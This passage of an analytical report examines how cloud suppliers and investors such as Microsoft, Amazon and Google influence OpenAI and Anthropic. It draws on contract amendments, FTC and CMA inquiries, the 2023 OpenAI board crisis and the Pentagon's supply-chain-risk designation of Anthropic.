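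About six weeks later, the April amendment ended the dispute by allowing OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers would get OpenAI's models directly on Amazon's Bedrock service within weeks, according to Marketing Edge. The public record shows that Microsoft held exclusive rights that overlapped with Amazon's plans and gave them up soon afterwards. Only anonymous sources connect Microsoft's decision to a threatened lawsuit.

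### What gave OpenAI more freedom

OpenAI accepted exclusivity in 2019, when, according to Nadella, no one else was willing to fund the lab. It got out of most of the restrictions after other companies began offering it tens of billions of dollars. This fits the prediction that labs concede most when money or compute is scarce and renegotiate when it is plentiful. The broad exclusivity of January 2023 may also fit, even though ChatGPT had just become a success. Microsoft was already preparing that investment in April 2022, so the terms may reflect OpenAI's weaker position at that time.

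#### New suppliers

In January 2025 OpenAI was planning Stargate, a data-centre programme larger than Microsoft alone was going to supply. Altman had complained that Microsoft could not meet OpenAI's computing needs, according to Windows Central. Microsoft joined Stargate as a partner and loosened its exclusivity, which let OpenAI use other suppliers, such as CoreWeave, with which it signed a $12 billion contract. OpenAI gained these suppliers partly because Microsoft allowed it to, so they cannot fully explain why Microsoft did so.

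They explain the April 2026 amendment better. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had agreements with Amazon's and Google's clouds by then. In a leaked memo, OpenAI described customer demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering". To enforce exclusivity, Microsoft would have had to oppose Amazon and turn away customers of a company it partly owned.

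#### New money

When outside money came with a deadline, it helped OpenAI less than the amount suggests. SoftBank's condition gave OpenAI a reason to finish the restructuring quickly, which let Microsoft ask for more. Amazon's first $15 billion was due before OpenAI had settled the dispute over Frontier, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement less urgently in April than it had in October.

#### The threat of an antitrust complaint

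In June 2025 OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, a step they called a "nuclear option". They considered asking federal regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign, according to Reuters' *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*. US regulators were already studying Microsoft, which made the threat more credible. The companies signed their memorandum less than three months later.

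That timing is suggestive, but the story rests on unnamed sources, and someone may have leaked it as a bargaining tactic. A complaint could also have delayed the restructuring that OpenAI needed. At most, the threat helps explain the October agreement. Microsoft had already loosened its exclusivity in January, and the reported conflict in 2026 was over a possible lawsuit by Microsoft.

#### Microsoft's own interests

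Microsoft stood to gain if OpenAI sold more, even through competitors. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and the joint statement of February 2026 confirmed that this included revenue from partnerships with other clouds. For every $100 that OpenAI earned through Amazon, Microsoft would receive $20 without providing any chips. As a shareholder, it would also benefit if the sale made OpenAI more valuable.

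Removing the cap on Microsoft's returns strengthened this incentive. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment. That figure was to rise 20 percent a year from 2025, which could roughly double it within four years. In February 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their new money, which would have made a 27 percent stake worth about $197 billion. OpenAI was also buying so much from Azure that by the autumn it brought Microsoft more revenue than Xbox did, Bishop reported.

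Microsoft's interests and the new suppliers together explain more of the changes than the antitrust threat does. Microsoft could profit from letting OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere, and other companies were able to supply it. Microsoft had also found it harder to keep its side of an exclusive arrangement. It told shareholders in its 2026 annual report that capacity constraints might lead it to change how it allocates computing power among its customers and partners.

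### What OpenAI gave in return

OpenAI gained much of its freedom in return for purchases, licences and payments. The table lists the main exchanges, although the companies did not say which concessions they traded for which.

| Date | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A way to get new capacity that Microsoft would not supply | A new, large Azure commitment |
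| October 2025 | Support for the restructuring, free choice of compute suppliers and some joint products | $250 billion of Azure purchases, uncapped returns, rights to models after AGI and freedom to pursue AGI itself |
| April 2026 | Sales through any cloud and a cap on what it pays Microsoft | An end to its own payments to OpenAI, and income that AGI cannot stop |

The agreement that gave OpenAI the right to leave Azure also committed it to spend far more there. The $250 billion it promised is about 19 times what Microsoft committed to invest in OpenAI, and nearly twice the $138 billion in OpenAI's two agreements with Amazon's cloud.

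The value of the April cap depends on how fast OpenAI grows. The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion, according to GeekWire, though neither company has confirmed the figure. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid 20 percent of all its revenue, it would reach the cap in just under four years, not long before the payments were due to end anyway. At $100 billion a year, it would do so in less than two years and keep all its revenue for the rest of the decade. The cap, like the end of exclusivity, is therefore worth most to OpenAI if it sells a lot through other clouds.

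#### Amazon's new rights

Amazon obtained some of the kinds of rights that Microsoft was giving up. Amazon is the only outside cloud that may distribute Frontier. Even though Microsoft allows sales through any cloud, OpenAI cannot offer Frontier through Google's cloud unless Amazon agrees or Amazon's contract has changed.

Amazon's remaining $35 billion also depends on the commercial partnership. Under the terms in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon may invest the money at any time, but it must do so if OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States. The obligation expires at the end of 2028, or possibly sooner. GeekWire found that it also ends if the companies terminate their collaboration agreement, which they have not published. Until Amazon has paid, a dispute over products could therefore cost OpenAI an investment almost three times as large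 as everything Microsoft committed.

Amazon redacted the milestones in its filing. During the negotiations, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, citing three unnamed people, that the money might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. Altman's remark about deals that stop at AGI does not rule this out, because an AGI milestone would require Amazon to pay OpenAI, whereas Microsoft's old clause would have ended Microsoft's rights once OpenAI declared AGI.

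## What competition authorities found when they examined the partnerships

Outsiders cannot read most contracts between labs and their suppliers, but competition authorities can demand copies, along with internal emails and strategy papers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both did so in 2024. They wanted to know whether the partnerships could harm competition, so they examined the labs' independence only where it affected that question.

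### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Lina Khan, then its chair, said the agency was examining whether these ties let dominant companies "exert undue influence or gain privileged access", Fortune (2024) reported. The FTC asked how far each company influenced its partner's decisions, including those about product launches, prices and hiring.

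The FTC published the findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by its technology staff on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff had no legal test to apply, because the FTC was using its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. To protect trade secrets, they left out which company many of the findings concerned. When they wrote that "at least one" partnership included a right, readers often cannot tell whether Microsoft, Amazon or Google held it.

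All three cloud companies had a financial interest in their partner lab, and some also received part of its revenue. Some internal documents discussed the cloud company eventually buying the lab, although not every company welcomed the idea.

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company early notice of important decisions. The staff found that companies used these rights to differing extents. They also noted that Reid Hoffman had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

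The right that most directly affected a lab's decisions concerned the release of its models. At least one lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly, so it could not attract customers to its own service with earlier releases or better versions. One cloud company called simultaneous release its "core ask" and also sought equal features, prices and marketing. A lab with such a contract could still withhold a dangerous model from everyone, but it would find it harder to release the model in stages, starting with its own customers, whose use it can monitor more closely.

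The labs also promised to spend much of their investors' money on the investors' own clouds, which the staff called "circular spending". Documents from several companies connected the investments to the cloud contracts, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the two. One company listed the lab's spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. According to another document, building data centres for a lab carried little risk because the cloud company could resell the capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money. Hold-up theory implies that a supplier with such good alternatives is in a strong position if it later has a dispute with the lab.

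In return, the labs received discounts, some much larger than those cloud companies advertise. They also received chips that others could not get. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. In resource dependence theory, this kind of discretion over a scarce resource gives a supplier power.

#### What the cloud companies could learn

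Cloud companies received information that a competitor would value. At least one saw its partner lab's weekly revenue trends, and one described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure. Some exchanged employees with their partner labs, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

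One cloud company described its partnership with an AI lab as a "bridge" until its own model could compete, so the prospect of losing the lab's business may not have restrained it for long.

The staff also found evidence of how long it takes to change suppliers. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later.

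### What the commissioners disagreed about

All five commissioners voted to publish the report. In the FTC's announcement, Khan said the report showed how such partnerships could tie labs to one supplier, keep essential resources from start-ups and expose sensitive information. The two Republican commissioners objected to the fifth section, in which the staff discussed possible effects on competition.

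In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), FTC Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He advised readers to skip the section containing those conclusions or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to weaken them as competitors.

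*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) rejected the same section but said that the report "leaves no doubt" about the cloud companies' significant role in shaping AI products and markets. Holyoak suggested that the FTC might also examine whether contracts between these companies contain design requirements that restrict free speech. The staff did not report finding such a requirement, but one could let a supplier influence the output of a lab's model to the public, which would seriously limit the lab's independence.

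The commissioners therefore largely agreed about what the contracts contained but disagreed about their possible effects. Khan had documents, such as the plan to train on a partner's outputs, to support her warning about sensitive information. But the published evidence does not show that a lab lost business or changed a decision as a result. Ferguson was right that the study could not measure such effects, as the staff had said. His objection does not weaken the staff's description of the rights, which appears in a separate section that he and Holyoak accepted.

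### How UK merger law treats influence

The CMA can review a deal as a merger if one company gains enough control over another, and UK law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to materially affect a company's policy. The second is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and the highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. A supplier that could press a lab into dropping one product might have material influence, while one that could decide the lab's whole product strategy would have de facto control. A rise from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

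The deal also needs a sufficient connection with the UK. At the time of the Anthropic cases, the company gaining a new investor had to have UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK. The CMA must normally act within four months of the deal or of learning the important facts about it.

Under the CMA's guidance, influence can come from votes, board seats, supply contracts or financial dependence. The CMA may also consider whether a company avoids certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with an investor, so in principle it can take account of a lab that defers to an investor without being asked.

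The law firm Weil explains that the CMA first set out its approach to AI partnerships in a case about Microsoft and the French lab Mistral. The main question was whether a compute or distribution contract made the lab so dependent that the supplier could influence its commercial policy. The CMA found that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral. It then decided three cases involving OpenAI or Anthropic.

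| Partnership | Date of decision | Finding on influence | Why the CMA could not review it as a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | None reached | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' share of supply were too low |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Google had not reached the lowest level of control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | A high degree of material influence, but not de facto control | Microsoft's level of control had not risen since 2019 |

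### Google's and Amazon's influence over Anthropic

Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, loans that could convert into more non-voting shares, and contracts to supply its compute and distribute its models. A side letter also let Google consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The companies signed the first version of this letter in October 2022, but the CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's investment.

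The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seats. The CMA accepted that Google's consultation rights could in principle have a similar effect, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. The CMA also read a large number of internal documents and found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google when it set its commercial policy.

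The CMA then examined Google's role as a supplier. Anthropic used Amazon as its primary cloud provider, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. The CMA thought Anthropic had arranged its supply to avoid depending on one company. Employees of Google and Anthropic were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters, and no supply or funding contract required Google's consent to Anthropic's plans. The CMA did not treat the availability of other suppliers as decisive since, in its view, a lab with several suppliers could still be under the influence of one of them.

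This is good evidence that a supplier that invests without voting rights can have little influence, because the CMA could check the companies' claims against their documents. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's independence in general, because Anthropic relied more on another supplier than on Google.

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it considered Amazon's $4 billion investment, its contract to supply Anthropic with compute, and its consultation rights. The CMA thought such rights could contribute to material influence in some circumstances, but Amazon denied having that influence. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA could find no product or service for which the two companies had a combined 25 percent share, so the partnership fell outside its jurisdiction whether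 or not Amazon had material influence.

According to the CMA's summary of the decision, Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. This right did not let Amazon force a sale, but it might discourage another company from preparing a bid that Amazon could then outbid.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA became interested in Microsoft and OpenAI after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned within days with Microsoft's support. The CMA already believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, and it examined whether that influence had since grown into de facto control.

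The companies' accounts of their relationship call for some caution. In the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI's policy since 2019. This admission helped Microsoft, because it meant that the CMA was too late to review the original deal. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring and had its own reasons to complain. The internal documents are better evidence than either company's submissions, although the CMA redacted much of their content.

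#### Money

Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's management. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did, so Hoffman did not sit on the board as Microsoft's appointee. The 2023 agreements removed that right. Microsoft's remaining vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor.

Even so, the CMA found cases in which Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. OpenAI also told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights as leverage over the restructuring. The CMA described this right as a type of investor protection and thought Microsoft's potential use of it was consistent with a high degree of influence. This strengthens the case that Microsoft obtained better terms in October 2025 partly because OpenAI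 needed its consent.

#### Compute

The CMA found that control over OpenAI's compute let Microsoft put "significant pressure" on the lab. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds. The published decision does not explain exactly what Microsoft did. By January 2025 OpenAI could buy some compute elsewhere, but the CMA still thought Microsoft could use its supply to exert a high degree of influence.

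#### Licences and consent

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product with OpenAI's API. The CMA removed the details that would show whether Microsoft had objected. OpenAI also discussed adding ChatGPT to Apple's devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make that deal directly.

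#### Why this was not control

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but OpenAI's executives and staff also put heavy pressure on the board.

OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors, obtaining credit from banks, seeking compute from other suppliers and launching a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. The CMA therefore decided that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's commercial policy but not determine it. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute, which the companies had announced six weeks earlier. The CMA might have found this conclusion harder to reach a year before.

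The CMA formally launched its inquiry on March 4, 2025, and reached its decision the next day, according to its public case record, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure to promote economic growth had affected the result. The inquiry's one-day length is weak evidence of this, since the CMA had already been gathering information for almost 15 months.

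#### Comparing Microsoft with Google

The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, although neither investor could appoint a director when the CMA decided the cases. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier for years and held an exclusive licence, while Google was one of several suppliers to Anthropic and had no exclusivity. This contrast supports the view that a lab's independence depends more on whether it has alternative suppliers than on whether its investors can vote.

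Two cases are too few to establish whether non-voting investments protect a lab's independence, especially as Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and had some vetoes. Google's lack of votes may still have helped to keep its influence low. But Microsoft's example shows that a supplier can have considerable influence over a lab without being able to choose any of its directors.

### Why a finding of no merger is not a finding of independence

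The CMA wrote that its Microsoft decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Joel Bamford, who ran its mergers work, repeated this in public, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The CMA had found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, but it could not act because that influence was more than five years old.

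Merger law also covers only some of the decisions that matter to a lab's independence. The CMA looks at influence over a company's "policy", meaning its behaviour in the market, including its strategic direction and commercial aims. Decisions about which products to build and whom to sell them to clearly qualify. A decision to support an AI law, or to delay a model on safety grounds, might qualify only if it affected the lab's business strategy. An inquiry that found no commercial influence could therefore miss pressure on a lab over a public statement.

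The CMA also assessed one investor at a time. In Google's case, it was partly reassured that other investors might want different things. That protection disappears when the investors agree. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all opposed the same law, a lab that could safely displease any one of them might hesitate to displease all three, even though none had material influence by itself.

Companies can also design deals to stay below the legal thresholds. In May 2024, civil-society groups told the CMA that large technology companies had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny" and asked for a full initial investigation of all three partnerships (Article 19, 2024). Their submission is advocacy, and the published decisions do not establish why the companies chose non-voting shares. But if they did so to avoid merger review, a finding of no merger would mostly show that they had structured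 the deals successfully for that purpose.

Scrutiny may have helped the labs in another way. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while US, UK and EU authorities were examining the partnership. If it did so to reassure them, the inquiries reduced its access to OpenAI's plans without a formal order.

### The proposal to make Google sell its stake

The US Justice Department went further than the FTC or the CMA. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the department asked the court to make Google sell its interests in AI companies whose products might compete with search, which would have included its stake in Anthropic.

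The proposal would have forced Google to sell its shares in Anthropic even though they carried no votes, which fits the theory that a stake can soften competition without voting rights. But the sale would have left Google's compute contract with Anthropic in place. Google could still have withheld chips in a dispute, and it would have had less reason not to once it no longer owned shares in Anthropic.

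Anthropic opposed the proposal, arguing that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The judge's September 2025 ruling on remedies did not require Google to sell its stake. Anthropic's objection shows that it preferred keeping Google as an investor to a hurried sale. But the objection is weak evidence about whether Google influenced Anthropic, because a lab would have had reason to object whether it needed money or feared its supplier.

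### What authorities have done since

Later action has mostly concerned the cloud companies' power over customers in general. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC was opening a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. The investigation continued under Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman three days after the staff report came out. The FTC still listed him as chairman in June 2026.

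In January 2025 the CMA provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had strong positions in the supply of AI computing power. It also thought their partnerships with labs might affect competition in that market. In July 2025 it recommended that its digital markets team consider investigating Amazon and Microsoft, which could lead to special rules for their cloud services. It did not soon re-examine Anthropic's investors. In January 2026 the CMA's public case page, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), had not been updated since December 2024.

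In June 2024, the European Commission decided that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. EU merger law requires a greater degree of control than the UK's test of material influence, so the decision provides little evidence about weaker forms of pressure. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face extra duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Rules that made it easier to switch cloud providers could reduce a lab's dependence even if no authority reviewed its investors' shares.

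#### Contracts have outgrown the evidence

The companies gave the FTC documents up to September 2024, and its staff added public information up to January 2025. The table compares the spending commitments the staff knew about with later ones.

| Commitment | In the FTC's report | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Amazon | At least $4 billion, before a further deal in November 2024 | At least $110.0 billion (2026) |
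| Anthropic to Google | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion (2026) |
| OpenAI to Microsoft | "Billions" | Another $250 billion (October 2025) |

Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon came to about $0.8 billion a year. Its minimum commitment to Amazon now averages $11 billion a year, nearly 14 times as much. Its minimum commitment to Google is larger still, although Google was its secondary supplier when the CMA found that Google had no material influence over it. The CMA's evidence about Google therefore dates from a time when Google was a much less important supplier to Anthropic than it is now.

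The findings may also overstate how dependent the labs are now. Anthropic has added Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers and now has far more cash than it did, while OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud. A new inquiry might find that Microsoft has less influence over OpenAI than it did in March 2025.

Anthropic's UK turnover is probably now large enough for the CMA to review its partnerships. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and it would pass the threshold if 0.2 percent of that came from UK customers. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon or Google had recently gained influence. If it decided that Amazon already had material influence in 2024, it could face the same time limit that kept it from reviewing Microsoft's influence.

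## What happened when labs came under open pressure

Open disputes provide evidence of what happens when a lab and its supplier disagree, while contracts and investigations mostly establish what the supplier could do. OpenAI and Microsoft clashed over the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive and over a test of GPT-4 in India. Anthropic's two best-documented cases did not begin with a supplier. One was a dispute with the US military that could have affected Anthropic through its cloud companies, and the other was Anthropic's decision to delay a training run while it was paying for chips.

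### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They did not need any investor's consent. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

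Microsoft had no vote to reverse the decision, but it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs. Early on Monday, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

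People who resign in protest usually lose their pay and the tools they work with. Microsoft's offer would have spared OpenAI's staff most of that loss. Microsoft owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and had a licence to use those models, so a team that moved could have continued much of the same work. "We are below them, above them, around them," Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week. An investor with the same financial stake but no licence or data centres could have offered salaries, but not the models and computing power needed to continue the work.

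The directors could still have refused. According to the staff letter, they had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". But they negotiated. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of what had happened.

#### Evidence from Musk's lawsuit

Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, so he had misjudged the staff before Microsoft made its offer. He also testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders joined a call and raised practical obstacles. Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, which Nadella described in court, helps explain why it acted so quickly.

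The most relevant exhibits, reported by GeekWire, are messages between Altman and Microsoft executives, including Nadella, about who might join a new board. They are good evidence that an investor without a vote had some say in choosing directors. They don't show that Microsoft could veto anyone, and the outgoing directors had to agree to the result.

#### The observer seat

In late November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board. This would have given Microsoft earlier notice of many plans, though perhaps not of a dismissal, since directors can meet without an observer.

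Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, writing that the new board had made significant progress and that the role was no longer necessary. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors, including Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore still hear about OpenAI's plans without holding a formal position that competition authorities could object to.

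#### Whether votes mattered

Because Microsoft had no votes, the board could initially remove a chief executive whom Microsoft, the company's largest investor, wanted to keep. Directors appointed by Microsoft could have warned it or argued against the dismissal, and might have changed the result. But the decision lasted only five days, because the board could not keep the company running without its staff.

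Nobody knows how many employees would have moved to Microsoft. They had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Other investors were also pressing for his return, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of researchers who left. The board would therefore have faced a revolt even if Microsoft had stayed neutral, which fits the CMA's conclusion that Microsoft was influential but did not drive events. Microsoft's offer probably made the revolt more credible and shortened it.

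### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft could also release OpenAI's technology in its own products, so the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review important releases before they reached the public. The board was a way for OpenAI to keep some control over models its investor already had the right to use.

In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not announce until March 2023. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test.

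Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, Microsoft acknowledged that it had run small tests mixing Bing's results with results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. Because this admission went against Microsoft's interest and contradicted its earlier denial, it is stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's second-hand account.

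OpenAI's public response was much less specific. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company was proud of its safety record, but did not explain who at OpenAI had known about the test. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), the nonprofit's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test. Hagey also writes that Altman had told the directors the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

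OpenAI's board had all the votes at the nonprofit, but they were of little use on a decision it did not know about. Microsoft could run the test without any votes because it already had the model. If the companies' agreement required approval even for small tests, Microsoft broke it. Neither company has published the rules, so the board may have had authority only over full releases. OpenAI's managers may also have known of the test and accepted it, in which case the failure was partly that they did not tell their own directors.

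The test seems to have had no lasting consequences for the partnership. Microsoft launched its new Bing in February 2023, two weeks after the companies announced their largest investment deal. OpenAI could have protested more strongly, but Microsoft was its main source of money and its only cloud provider. Outsiders cannot tell whether that dependence kept OpenAI from doing so or its managers thought the test was harmless.

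### The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic

Anthropic's most serious dispute was with a customer, the US military. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department that its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

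President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The government had never before applied this label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

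#### How the label could reach Anthropic's compute

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defence contractors as well as Anthropic's suppliers. They and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. On February 27 Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced each cloud company to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. One that chose the Pentagon would have had to stop selling Claude and stop renting chips to Anthropic. Anthropic could then have lost most of its compute.

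The formal measures were narrower. In April, MeriTalk explained that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere. On that reading, Amazon would have to keep Claude out of systems it ran for the military, but could sell it to a bank and continue to supply Anthropic with chips.

Even a narrow ban can have wider effects because contractors must prove they comply. Suppose a company earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and Claude saves it $2 million on other work. If it cannot easily keep the two kinds of work apart, it may drop Claude altogether to avoid risking its Pentagon revenue. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess this option, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

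#### What the suppliers did

In early March, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Department of War. Google and Amazon also said their customers could keep using Claude for work unconnected with defence. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a court order blocking the designation. None of the three publicly told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms.

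Less is known about what they said in private. Reuters reported in March, citing unnamed sources, that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that some venture capital investors were trying to calm the conflict. Some reportedly thought Amodei had antagonised officials unnecessarily. The report doesn't establish that Amazon or anyone else pressed Anthropic to give way, since an investor can encourage talks without asking a lab to abandon its position. Anthropic kept its two restrictions.

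Amazon and Google increased their investments while the label stood. Large cloud companies contributed $15 billion to Anthropic's spring funding round, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon also raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter. That increase is more than five times the maximum value of the cloud contract Amazon shares with three other companies. The comparison leaves out Amazon's other federal business and the harm a hostile administration could do to the company, but it shows why Amazon would not readily abandon Anthropic.

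The cloud companies also had their own reasons to oppose the Pentagon. They sell the government many products under terms of use, and a precedent for blacklisting a company over such terms could be used against them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google, welcomed a ruling for Anthropic in August (Wham, 2026, *Tech Industry Encouraged by California Federal Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). After Anthropic lost in another court, the association warned of greater uncertainty for contractors (CCIA, 2026, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*).

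#### Why the court rulings differ

The Pentagon issued two designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Reports from August that Anthropic won and reports from October that it lost are therefore both correct.

| | Designation under section 3252 of title 10 | Designation under section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
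| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend it |
| Main ruling | Found it unlawful on August 27 | Upheld it by two votes to one on September 25 |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

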